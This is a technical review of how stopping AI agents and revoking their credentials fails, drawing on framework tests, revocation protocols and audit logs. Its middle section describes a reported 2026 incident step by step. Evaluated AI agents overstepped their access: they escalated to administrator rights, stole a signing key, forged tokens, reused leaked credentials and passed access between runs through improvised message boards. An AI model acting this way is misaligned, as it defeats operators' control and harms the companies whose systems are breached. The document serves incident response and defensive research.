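Even with a complete list, each provider has to install fences, list its carriers and issue receipts. The protocols agents use today supply only part of this. For example, cancelling a task or revoking a token gives the verifier some evidence but doesn't install a fence. Zhu and Wang ran their protocol only on their own software, so they have shown that the design can work, but not that any commercial service supports it.

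Santos-Grueiro's repair for Kafka gives some idea of what cooperation involves. It adds a fence that records which version of the permissions Kafka used to authorize each request. After a revocation, the fence blocks new requests under the old version and reports success only when the requests already authorized under it have finished. The 644-line prototype hooks into Kafka's own code and lowered median throughput by 15 to 19% on a small test cluster. An organisation could add such a fence to Kafka servers it runs itself, but not to another company's service.

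Good evidence is scarce too. Santos-Grueiro tested on eight operations whether his tool would withhold a verdict when it lacked evidence, and it withheld one for seven. He didn't choose the eight to represent services in general, so the result doesn't estimate how often this would happen across services.

Confirmation that a revocation notice has arrived doesn't prove that access has stopped. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) follows a notice through six stages: the issuer records the revocation, queues the notice and gets an acknowledgement of delivery; the receiver stores the notice; the gateways enforce it; and no further effect occurs. The paper compares two possible runs that are identical through the fourth stage, when the receiver stores the notice. Every gateway then enforces the notice in one run, but in the other, one gateway never receives it and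 lets a call through. No rule based only on the first four stages can tell these runs apart.

They also produced the bad run on real servers. They cut the connection between one receiver and its four gateways, and 112 of 225 calls still took effect, even though the receiver had acknowledged and stored the notice. Those 112 were the calls assigned to the four gateways, so the result shows that the failure is possible but does not measure how often it happens.

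Zhu and Wang apply the same kind of argument to a provider that gives no useful evidence. Such a provider might have no work left, or it might hold a delayed job that can still act under the old authority. If the two cases look identical from outside, a verifier that reports "quiescent" will be wrong when a job remains, and one that never reports it can't certify a provider that has finished. The provider has to supply a list of pending work, a fence or a reliable expiry time, because better verification software couldn't tell the two cases apart.

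Expiry is the most modest of these requests. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes *heartbeat* credentials, which depend on regular proof that the parent agent is still running. When an operator ends the parent, its sub-agents lose their authority after a short "zombie window", as long as the assumptions about clocks and keys hold. Ending a process would then do more of what people expect. It wouldn't recall the laptop message, because the queue accepted that message before the credential expired.

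### Effects that have already happened

A certificate of quiescence doesn't undo anything. If the provider accepted the laptop order at 09:54, a minute before its fence took effect, the certificate accounts for the order with a receipt and the order stands. Zhu and Wang treat later delivery as part of the same effect, so the laptops could arrive the next day, after the verifier has declared the root quiescent. Returning them for a refund is a separate task that needs its own authorization. The protocol also can't erase information the agent has already read.

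The proofs also don't cover a provider that fabricates its evidence, or an intruder who controls a fence or the key that signs the certificates. In these cases, a verifier could return "quiescent" for a root that isn't quiescent.

Zhu and Wang can guarantee that a certificate will eventually arrive only under two further assumptions, including that every required system eventually installs its fence and reports back. If one provider stays offline permanently, the verdict can remain "indeterminate" indefinitely. They let each organisation decide whether to isolate the missing system or escalate the problem, as long as nobody relabels the verdict as "quiescent".

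## What experiments found after a stop or a revocation

Without a certificate of quiescence, an operator depends mostly on the stop controls built into agent software. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build the program around a model.

### Cancelling a run in six frameworks

Each test program runs a small fixed workflow with no language model. Its tool adds a line to a log where a real tool would send an email or take a payment. Khan decided before each run what would count as a violation, so every test has a yes-or-no result. In the cancellation tests, a violation occurs if the log line appears after the caller sees that the run has stopped.

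The tests ran without a model because the framework handles cancellation, and a model would only have made the results vary from run to run. As a result, the tests can't show how often a real agent is partway through an action when somebody cancels it.

| Framework | Cancelled during a tool on a worker thread | Cancelled during an asynchronous tool | Time limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Effect landed | Stopped | Effect landed |
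| LlamaIndex Workflows | Effect landed | No result | Stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Effect landed | Stopped | Effect landed |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Effect landed | Stopped | Asynchronous tool stopped; framework refuses a time limit on other tools |
| CrewAI | Effect landed | No result | Effect landed before the caller heard of the timeout |
| LangGraph.js | Does not apply | Effect landed | Effect landed |

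In all five Python frameworks, tools running in worker threads still took effect after the run was cancelled. A worker thread is a separate line of execution inside the agent process, which frameworks use for ordinary tools that would otherwise block the rest of the program. Cancelling the run ends the framework's wait for the thread but does not stop the thread. An asynchronous tool returns control to Python whenever it waits, such as for a network reply, and Python can stop it then. JavaScript cannot interrupt such a tool, so LangGraph.js acknowledged the cancellation but the tool still took effect.

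Whether the cancel button works depends on how a developer wrote each tool. Two tools that both send email can behave differently when cancelled, and an operator at the control panel would have no reason to suspect the difference.

The frameworks differed more over time limits. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed a deadline from outside, and the action took effect after that deadline. CrewAI reported the timeout only once the tool had finished. Nothing took effect after the report, so this wasn't a violation by his definition, but the caller waited past the deadline and the action still happened. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejects a time limit on a tool that it couldn't stop. This seems the best behaviour, because the developer discovers the problem while writing the program and not during an emergency.

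Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments. However, only the Python version of LangGraph was tested in more than one release, so later versions of the others may behave differently. A "stopped" in the table also applies only to the program he tested. LlamaIndex, for example, passed his timeout test, but he found a user's report in the frameworks' public issue trackers of a LlamaIndex handler that ran to completion after a cancellation or a timeout.

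Khan also found that an action could take effect while a run was paused for a person's approval, so a rejection would come too late to prevent it. This was possible in all five frameworks that had such an approval gate.

### Killing the process, and starting it again

The cancellation tests left the agent process running, so the worker thread could finish. Killing the process would end its threads, but it wouldn't call back a request that a tool had already sent.

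Restarting an agent brings a different risk, which is that it may repeat actions it has already taken. When LangGraph resumes a paused run, it repeats the interrupted step from the beginning, so anything the agent did in that step before the pause happens twice. Khan reported to LangGraph's developers that if the process dies while the framework is saving its progress, the framework may later repeat a step it had finished. This happened on some machines and not on others, and several other developers reproduced it. If an operator kills a LangGraph agent at the wrong moment and a supervisor restarts it, the agent could make the same payment twice.

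Temporal, an engine for running long workflows reliably, avoids this problem by recording the result of each finished step. When a test forced it to rebuild a workflow from these records, it did not repeat a finished action. Its cancellation was no more certain than the frameworks', though. A tool that sent Temporal regular progress signals received the cancellation and stopped, but without these signals the same tool acted after the caller had seen the cancellation. This matches Temporal's documentation, which describes cancellation as cooperative.

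### A gate that every effect must pass

Khan's repair leaves the frameworks as they are and puts a separate program, SoundGate, between the tools and the outside world. The developer wraps each tool so that it asks the gate for permission before it acts. The request names the run and includes a key that stays the same if the framework repeats the action. The gate then works through these checks:

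1. If the operator has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released an action with this key in this run, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has already rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the request until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action, and the tool goes ahead.

If a worker thread survives a cancellation, the gate refuses its request at the first check and the thread does nothing. With the gate in place, actions no longer took effect after a cancellation in any of the six frameworks. This works only if the operator's cancellation reaches the gate as well as the framework.

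To measure the gate's overhead, he used customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark by other researchers, with GPT-4o as the agent. He ran twenty episodes with the gate and twenty without, and had the gate approve every write immediately. The gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write, and at most 3.3, in episodes that lasted more than half a minute. It let through all twenty of the agent's writes. The sample is small, and he calls the result a first signal. In a separate load test, a version that saves each decision to disk before answering, so that cancellations survive a crash, had median delays of about 7 to 11 milliseconds. Either delay seems trivial next to the time a model takes to choose an action.

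The guarantee holds only if no path bypasses the gate. The wrapper is about twenty lines of code, but a developer has to find and wrap every tool that can change something, and any tool they miss bypasses the gate. Khan therefore configured the operating system to block every network connection from the tool's process except the one to the gate, so a missed tool fails with an error that somebody is likely to notice. Tools that act through shared files or other local channels need similar restrictions.

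Residual authority is harder for the gate to stop, because someone with a copy of the agent's access token can present it directly to the resource server, which doesn't check with the gate. A responder therefore still has to revoke the token. An exception would be a gateway like the one South describes, where the agent's side never holds the service's key, so the key can't be copied from there.

The gate also can't recall an action it has released. A tool that gets its release just before a cancellation can act just after it, which is the same sort of gap that Santos-Grueiro found in Kafka. If the gate goes down, the wrapped tools don't act. That is sensible for payments and deletions, but an outage at the gate stops every agent that uses it.

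### Six stages of a revocation

SoundGate is a single program, so an operator only has to report a cancellation to one system. A larger organisation may have many gateways that each keep a copy of an agent's permissions, and the revocation has to reach all of them. In their paper on revocation notices, Liu and colleagues label the stages of this process C0 to C5.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
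| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has saved a signed notice for delivery |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has checked the notice and saved it |
| C4 | Every gateway on the list has saved an instruction to deny, and has issued a receipt |
| C5 | No action has taken effect through those gateways during an agreed observation period |

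For a revocation *e* and an observation period *W*, their definition of completion is

Complete(*e*, *W*) = C0(*e*), and C4(*g*, *e*) and C5(*g*, *e*, *W*) for every gateway *g* on the list.

C1, C2 and C3 don't appear in the formula. They show that the notice is progressing, and an organisation can use them to find where it stalled.

The proof that evidence ending at C3 isn't enough uses the two runs described earlier, which match up to that stage. A program with only that evidence has to give the same answer for both, but the correct answer is "complete" for the run in which every gateway obeyed and "not complete" for the run with the stale gateway.

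One solution is to collect evidence from C4 and C5. The other is to make a stronger assumption about the gateways, for example that each one refuses all calls once it has lost contact with its receiver for a minute. A responder could then wait a minute and know that no stale gateway was still accepting calls. However, a broken connection would also stop every agent with valid permission.

The paper also tests its own monitoring program, which applies the full definition, against two simpler rules on eight prepared cases. The revocation was complete in only one of them. A rule that treats C3 as completion classified all eight as complete, so it was wrong seven times. A rule that waits for every gateway's receipt was wrong five times, because a receipt doesn't rule out an action that had already got through. The full definition made no mistakes, but the cases were designed around it, so the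 counts show how the rules differ and don't measure how often each would fail in use.

### Sixteen hosts and a deliberate fault

The main experiment ran on 16 servers rented from Amazon. Keycloak, an open-source login server, was the issuer and sent signed revocation notices to two receivers. Each receiver passed them on to four gateways, which controlled access to a file service and a database. The workload was a fixed set of 225 calls, each of which would create one file or one database row if a gateway let it through. The researchers counted the files and rows directly instead of relying on what the gateways reported.

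The experimenters deliberately caused the fault with a firewall rule on the second receiver that blocked only its messages to its four gateways. Keycloak could still reach the receiver, and calls could still pass through the gateways to the files and the database. If a call made after the revocation took effect, the only plausible reason was that its gateway had not received notice of the revocation.

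The experiment ran in blocks, each with a phase of normal delivery, a phase with the fault and a recovery phase with the firewall rule removed. Half the blocks began with normal delivery and half with the fault. After 30 blocks, the researchers set up a second group of 16 servers and ran another 30. The two deployments gave identical totals:

| Phase | Calls in each deployment | Calls that took effect |
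|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | 6,750 | 0 |
| Fault | 6,750 | 3,360 |
| Recovery | 6,750 | 0 |

In every fault phase, 112 of the 225 calls (49.78%) took effect, although the second receiver had reached C3 each time. In the recovery phase, the gateways refused every call once they received the notice, which shows that the gateways themselves were working.

The 49.78% resulted from the network layout. The researchers assigned the 225 calls to the eight gateways in turn, so seven gateways got 28 calls and one got 29. The four gateways behind the blocked connection got 28 each, or 112 of the 225 calls. If the fault had cut off only one of them, the share would have been 28 out of 225, or about 12%. Liu and colleagues predicted the count before the experiment and didn't run a significance test because the result never varied. The 60 blocks show that the set-up behaves the same way every time,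 but they don't show what happens in real organisations, where nobody has measured how often a link like this breaks.

A smaller version of the experiment, run on one machine, replaced the gateways' own decision code with Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for checking permissions. The fault cut off all the file calls, again 112, and all of them took effect. This makes it unlikely that the main result came from a quirk in the researchers' gateway code.

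Once the receiver acknowledged the notice, Keycloak recorded it as delivered and stopped holding it for collection. A second delivery route from the issuer therefore wouldn't have fixed the fault. The fix needs something that detects when the gateways' receipts are missing.

The researchers compared some possible repairs in a simulation of 1,000 gateways. When revocation notices to 20% of the gateways were suppressed, a system in which gateways could also get missed notices from one another let through an average of 0.9 revoked calls per gateway, compared with about 50 for a system in which gateways checked a central log every ten seconds. At 50% suppression, the first system still let through only 1.7, but it exceeded the message limit the researchers had set in advance, which they report as a failure. The simulation used behavioural models rather than real products, so the gap between the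 two systems is more informative than the exact figures.

### What a working agent did next

Liu and colleagues tested how an agent reacts when its access disappears, which a fixed list of calls can't show. They gave ten tasks involving files or databases to the unmodified agent from MCPMark, a public benchmark of tasks with MCP tools. The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model well behind the current ones. After the agent made its first tool call but before it received the result, the test program logged the user out at Keycloak and waited until both receivers had the notice. The agent was then free to retry, switch tools or stop.

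The agent was tested with normal delivery and under the fault, in 20 runs each. With normal delivery, it made 31 further calls, and the gateways denied all of them. Under the fault, it made 344 further calls, which all reached the tool servers and produced 145 effects on the files and databases. The agent didn't need to evade any controls to make these calls, and it had no indication that anything had changed.

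The agent made fewer calls when the gateways denied them, probably because it tended to give up. The counts of 31 and 344 therefore depend partly on the treatment, and a responder can't use their ratio to judge how much worse a missed notice makes things. Missed notices also didn't always lead to a change. In four of the 20 runs under the fault, the agent either stopped after its first call or made calls that altered nothing.

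The agent also performed poorly, passing the benchmark in only four of the main test's 60 runs, which included 20 with no revocation. A more capable agent might finish its task in fewer calls, or do far more before anyone noticed. The test shows that an agent can keep changing data after its revocation appears to have succeeded, but not how much damage is likely.

### Which step refuses a late effect

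Zhu and Wang used their own software to test which part of a shutdown blocks an action that the agent has already started. They compared cancellation with two steps from their protocol for root-scoped quiescence: the root cut, which retires a grant in the central ledger, and the fence at the service that receives the action.

Their suite has 17 cases, of which seven involve a late effect. In the basic comparison, a separate worker process first confirms that it has an action ready. The test program sends a cancellation, the worker acknowledges it, and the worker then submits the action anyway. Only the other steps the operator takes differ:

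| What the operator did | Late effect | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | Accepted | 2 of 2 |
| Cancellation and root cut, without a fence | Accepted | 1 of 1 |
| Cancellation, root cut and fence | Refused | 2 of 2 |
| Root cut and fence, then a restart of the ledger | Refused | 1 of 1 |
| Root cut and fence, with a process still holding the old state | Refused | 1 of 1 |

The second row matches the laptop order at 09:54, which the provider could still accept because its fence wasn't up yet. In the last row, a second process loaded the permissions before the cut and tried to act on them afterwards. The attempt failed because the software makes every process reload the current state before an action goes through. The stale gateways in Liu and colleagues' experiment had no such check and accepted the calls.

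Each row has only one or two cases, far too few for an estimate, but the program is deterministic, so repeating them would add little. The worker submitted its action after the cancellation because the researchers had programmed it to. The comparison isolates the effect of the fence, since the same action succeeded without it and failed with it.

The remaining ten cases cover matters such as missing evidence and conflicting requests. All 17 cases came out as expected, and a separately written checking program produced the same result each time. The checking program also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to look valid. However, the researchers wrote both programs, so both could contain the same mistaken assumption.

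The tests used no outside service, and the "effects" were harmless entries in a local file. Zhu and Wang analysed process exit and token revocation on paper but did not include them in these tests.

### How far the three studies reach

The studies stopped different things, and they relied to different degrees on software that the researchers had written themselves:

| Study | What the researchers stopped or withdrew | Software from other developers | Software written for the study |
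|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | A run, by cancellation or a time limit | Six agent frameworks and Temporal | Test workflows, tools and the gate |
| Liu and colleagues | A user's login session | Keycloak, Open Policy Agent, and the MCPMark agent with its tools | Receivers, gateways and the link between them and Keycloak |
| Zhu and Wang | A task and the grant behind it | None | The ledger, the worker and the service that accepts or refuses |

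Khan's cancellation results are the easiest to apply because they concern software that developers can download today. His evidence for the gate is weaker, since he designed both the gate and most of its tests. Liu and colleagues' main result depends on gateways they built, so it shows how a system of this design can fail, but not that any particular product does. Zhu and Wang's test suite mainly confirms that their program follows their own rules.

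The papers by Khan and by Zhu and Wang are preprints. The paper by Liu and colleagues is formatted for a conference at the end of November 2026. All three papers describe their tests in enough detail for others to check, and checking the framework tests in particular shouldn't take long.

The three designs also tie the stop to different things, which matters once an agent has passed work on. SoundGate refuses actions from a cancelled run. In the laptop example, the worker that takes the message from the queue may request permission under its own run, in which case the cancellation would not block the purchase. Zhu and Wang's fence checks the grant behind the action, so it would block the purchase as long as the message still records which grant it came from.

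None of the three studies ended an agent's process and then tried its leftover credentials on a commercial service. A security team could do this fairly easily by killing a test agent that uses the team's own accounts, continuing to present the agent's tokens to each service it had used, and recording when each service starts to refuse them. Repeating the test with a revocation at a known time would show how much of the delay comes from the issuer and how much from each service.

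## What incident reports show about revoking credentials

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident became an unplanned test of revocation, because the agents collected and reused credentials for weeks while responders at two companies tried to revoke them. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, is the fullest account. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, with access to an internal copy of Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages.

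### A shared credential and two new accounts

OpenAI runs its agents in separate jobs called workloads, and many of these shared an Artifactory credential by design. In May, agents began using the credential to leave files for one another as well as to install packages, and the files gradually became an improvised message board. The credential already allowed this, so the agents didn't have to bypass any access controls.

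On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into an administrator token, then used the token to create accounts with administrator rights. The main text of OpenAI's report mentions one account, while the timeline at the end lists two, created at 20:28 and 20:37 UTC. The service stores accounts like these in its own records, so ending the run would have left them in place, and revoking the token probably would have too.

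A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' network activity on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents kept their administrator access for another eight days.

### The revocation of 5 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account and other signs of administrator access. OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and new workloads no longer received the shared credential. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

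This was much more thorough than revoking one token, but agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, within about a day of the evaluations resuming, and had a new message board that afternoon. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on an OpenAI conference talk, adds that OpenAI had deleted the messages on the old board. However, OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the board's significance.

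The agents left credentials on the board, where others could find them, without recording a delegation. This made the board what Zhu and Wang call a carrier of authority, but a shutdown procedure that follows recorded delegations would have missed it.

### Credentials left for other runs

The new board soon held credentials for other companies' systems. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes on the platform, and posted them on the board. Early the next day, another agent obtained credentials from Hugging Face's production systems, which were on the board within half an hour.

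Agents in separate runs used what they found on the board. One took a production credential from it and read ten protected rows of a dataset. That agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas an unreleased research model had driven most of the attack, so the credential had passed between models as well as between runs.

If an operator ends the run that took a credential, every run that can read the board still has a copy. Something close to this may have happened on 12 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many agents' runs ended early that day, but they couldn't establish why. On the evening of 11 July, an agent had taken a key to Hugging Face's private network. Agents used the key at 22:59 on 12 July to connect an outside machine to that network,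 and about two hours later they were downloading source code through it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the run that took the key had ended by then, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### The stolen signing key

On 13 July, agents stole the private key that Artifactory used to sign its tokens. By 08:46 UTC they had forged an administrator token that the service accepted, and half an hour later they used it to list users, groups and permissions. The revocation on 5 July couldn't have helped, because it came before the theft. OpenAI seems to have learned of the theft only after another alert on 19 July, so nobody withdrew the key in the meantime.

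On 19 July, agents in a separate run found the stolen key among files that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They forged a new administrator token and regained control of the service. These agents used a different model from the agents behind the July attack. OpenAI notes that they did not need to keep a hidden program running in the service, because they could create new credentials at any time.

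This is probably the case's clearest example of authority passing from one run to another. The second group of agents only had to find the files before somebody replaced the key. They didn't have to repeat the theft or communicate with the first group.

### Stopping the runs from 19 July

The alert on 19 July concerned unusual requests to OpenAI's identity systems. These are the main events of the next 13 hours, in UTC:

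| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55 on 20 July | Responders delete the new administrator account |

The account therefore still existed more than seven hours after responders began stopping the runs. OpenAI doesn't report any use of the account during that time, and some runs may have continued for part of that period. Even so, stopping the runs and removing their access were separate tasks, and removing access took longer.

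In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI's timeline mentions only three such accounts individually, two of them from June. If responders had deleted only the accounts they had seen agents create, they would probably have missed most of the 22.

OpenAI also blocked its research workloads from using Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment. Blocking access should have made the forged tokens useless to those workloads, whether or not OpenAI replaced the signing key. OpenAI doesn't say whether it replaced the key or how many of the 956 secrets it replaced.

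Ending every use of the models took even longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads for the research model's family were shut down, but they later found another saved version in use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI's plans now include a tool for halting evaluations by workload, agent or task, but no comparable tool for cancelling the credentials that a run has collected.

### A request to revoke revoked credentials

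Responders found credentials for Hugging Face in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had revoked the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution while it was still assessing the damage. The company took these steps without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

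The repeated request did no harm, and the matching credentials suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the agents' outside storage account. Responders should keep a record of the credentials they revoke, because a revoked credential can still help identify an attacker.

The first production credentials appeared on the message board on 11 July, nine days before OpenAI's request. If Hugging Face had relied on the agents' operator to report the theft, those credentials might have worked for all nine days. OpenAI doesn't say how many Hugging Face credentials it found, or whether the others were still valid.

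Hugging Face had trouble compiling its own list of stolen credentials. It published a second account of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to a summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents had encoded their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after decoding it. Revoking only the credentials from the simple search would have left most of the stolen ones in use, so the precautionary rotation looks wise, even if it also replaced many that nobody had taken.

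### Access that revocation would not have stopped

On 5 July, OpenAI revoked credentials before it knew everything the agents had or could obtain. That was reasonable, since waiting would have left them with administrator access. But even a complete inventory of credentials that day would not have prevented what followed. The last column of this table is mostly an inference from how each kind of access works:

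| What agents used after 5 July | Date | What would have cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| A new message board | 8 July | Tighter limits on Artifactory itself |
| One-year tokens that Artifactory issued to anonymous callers | 9 July | Closing anonymous access and revoking the tokens |
| A leaked credential for somebody's account at an outside storage service | 9 July | Revocation by the account's owner or the service |
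| 14 leaked Hugging Face user tokens | 10 July | Revocation by the users or Hugging Face |
| Forged Artifactory administrator tokens | 13 and 19 July | Replacing the signing key |

Wijk and colleagues explain that agents could write on the main board with only the minimal permissions for installing packages. Any credential that let them do their assigned work also let them write there. Revoking the one-year tokens would have achieved little as long as Artifactory would issue more to a caller with no credential.

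OpenAI couldn't revoke the leaked tokens itself because other companies had issued them. It had some warning of this problem, since agents in an unrelated workload had used six leaked Hugging Face tokens on 26 May.

The agents also exploited vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems, which revoking credentials would not have fixed. Hugging Face fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It probably needed all three measures, because agents could have stolen the new credentials if the vulnerabilities had stayed open, or returned without using the vulnerabilities if the old credentials had still worked.

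### Where the accounts differ

The accounts agree on the main sequence but not on all the details:

| Point | OpenAI's report | Other account |
|---|---|---|
| First revocation | 5 July | 4 July (Willison) |
| OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face | 17 July | 16 July (Willison) |
| Hugging Face credentials in the 20 July request | Hugging Face had already rotated two | Hugging Face had already revoked them (Willison) |
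| First commands with full control of an outside machine | 11:34 on 9 July | 04:01 on 9 July (noze) |
| Use of a powerful shared credential at Hugging Face | Around midnight on 11 July | 22:43 on 11 July (noze) |

The first three differences are minor. Willison was summarising OpenAI's talk, and he may have dated some events to the start of a longer episode. His version of the 20 July exchange is neater than OpenAI's, which leaves unclear what happened to the other credentials.

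The differences in the last two rows could matter more to a responder. noze takes its times from Hugging Face's investigation, so each company may have found actions that the other missed. If both accounts refer to the same outside machine, someone who searched the logs only from 11:34 would miss more than seven hours of possible theft.

Accounts also differ on how long the attack lasted. The Decoder says two and a half days. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which runs from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, about four and a half days. That period includes preparation on other companies' systems. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face itself to 11–13 July.

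Hugging Face first said it discovered the compromise by correlating signals from its security tools. According to noze, Hugging Face later admitted that this correlation was missing during the attack. Both statements can be true if Hugging Face connected the signals late. The Decoder counts at least a week between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its models were responsible. By OpenAI's own dates, that realisation came 23 days after responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym on 27 June.

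### The Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, human attackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft, whose Drift product provides AI chatbots for companies' websites and connects to services such as Salesforce. The chatbots weren't acting on their own, but the companies still had to cancel credentials that someone else had copied, as they might when shutting down an agent. The publicly known dates come largely from press reports quoting Google and Salesloft.

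Google found that the attackers took data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August (Krebs on Security, 2025). On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the existing tokens, but didn't mention that they had been stolen. Google issued its warning on 26 August.

The security company Wiz reports that Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens, and that Google revoked the affected tokens for its own services. Wiz doesn't give dates, so it isn't clear how long the tokens remained valid after the last known data theft. Revoking them in bulk was easier than cleaning up after OpenAI's agents, because the tokens all belonged to one application. The issuers didn't need to work out which tokens the attackers had copied, but customers then had to reconnect the application.

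The first estimate of what the attackers could reach was again too small. CPO Magazine reports that Salesloft initially believed the theft affected only Salesforce users, before Google told every customer with a Drift integration to treat its tokens as compromised. The Stack quotes Google as saying that the attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They had searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other services, and cancelling the Drift tokens had no effect on those credentials.

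### How far the case reports can be trusted

Two cases can't show how common these failures are, especially since a company that stopped an agent and revoked its token in time would have little to publish.

The OpenAI case was also unusual, because training had made the research model highly persistent and some of its tasks may have been impossible. In OpenAI's later tests, adding the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An ordinary office assistant is much less likely to search for credentials.

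Both companies were describing their own conduct, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. OpenAI also set the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine. They give it as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) reported in August that it was 7 to 13 July, the dates Wijk and colleagues mostly focused on. They took no payment from OpenAI and found that its redactions, except where they noted otherwise, removed nothing important to their conclusions. However, OpenAI's response was outside their scope, and they didn't check its technical report. The record of what OpenAI revoked therefore depends on its own account and on checks by advisers it engaged, such as the security company CrowdStrike.

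The incident has no comparison group, so OpenAI's belief that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face can't be tested. The effect of the 5 July revocation is also hard to judge. The agents were back on the internet within days, but OpenAI's timeline shows no administrator access to the rebuilt Artifactory until 13 July, and the agents' attempts to gain it on 9 July failed. OpenAI had revoked the credentials, rebuilt the service and closed the known flaw at about the same time, so the case can't show which of these kept the agents out.

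## What logs leave out about an agent's permissions

The reports on the OpenAI incident mostly reconstruct what the agents did. A responder also has to establish whether an agent had permission for each action at the time, because that determines what needs repair. Either a control failed to block an action the agent had no permission for, or the control worked as configured and somebody had granted the agent too many permissions.

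An action log lists what the agent did, with the time and the result. An investigator can usually work out what happened from it, although that may take some work. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) explains that a tool log can establish what the agent submitted and what the tool returned. To show where the agent got an account number, for example, an investigator needs visible evidence linking the number to its source.

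*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) gives the example of GPT-Researcher, an application that researches topics for its users. Its log contains the user's task, the research plan, links to web pages and requests to the model's provider. The log doesn't show which code ran, so an analyst can't use it to find the function call where a compromise began. Without a tool to narrow down the candidates, the analyst has to inspect each call by hand.

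Permission is harder to establish, because it depends on events outside the agent, such as an administrator changing its scope.

### Findings that a bare log can't support

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) sets out when a record can support a yes-or-no finding about particular events. It can if some procedure can work out the correct answer from the record alone. No procedure can do this if two situations leave the same record but call for different answers, as Liu and colleagues argued about revocation notices.

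Janssen applies this to a bare log, which contains each action, its time and whether the system permitted it. Four findings are out of its reach:

| Finding | What the bare log lacks | Smallest addition |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The kind of data, and whether the channel led outside | Labels for the data and the channel |
| Could a person have intervened? | Whether someone had the power to stop the action, and the time to do it | Who had that power, and how long they had to use it |
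| Did an information barrier hold? | Whether a message drew on restricted material | A link from the reading to the sending, and labels for both sides |
| Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it? | The state of the grant at that moment | The delegation, any revocation and the scope, all tied to the time of use |

The third finding shows why checking one action at a time may not be enough. Suppose agent A may read confidential papers about a merger, and agent B may send messages to a trading desk. The log marks both actions as allowed, even if something A read ended up in B's message, which would be a breach.

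The fourth matters most after a shutdown. An "allowed" flag in a log can't settle it, because the flag records only what one checkpoint decided. In the earlier timeline, a self-checking server went on accepting a token for 48 minutes after a responder had revoked the grant. Its log would correctly show that the server allowed every request in that time, even though the agent no longer had permission.

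Janssen claims only that these additions are necessary. A record with all of them can still be incomplete or false. Janssen also doesn't measure how often investigators make mistakes in practice, but has designed an experiment in which three panels of practitioners would judge the same cases from a bare log, a log with links between events, or a fully labelled record. If the panel with the bare log did as well as the panel with the fully labelled record on findings that depend on links between events, the criterion would be false or trivial. The report contains the protocol but no results.

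### A test for permission at a given time

Janssen's fourth row can be turned into a test. Take an action *a* at time *t* under a grant *g*. The grant may rest on others upstream of it, for example when a user authorizes an assistant and the assistant authorizes a second agent. Then *a* was authorized at *t* if, for *g* and every grant *h* upstream of it,

start(*h*) ≤ *t* < end(*h*), and *a* is in scope(*h*, *t*)

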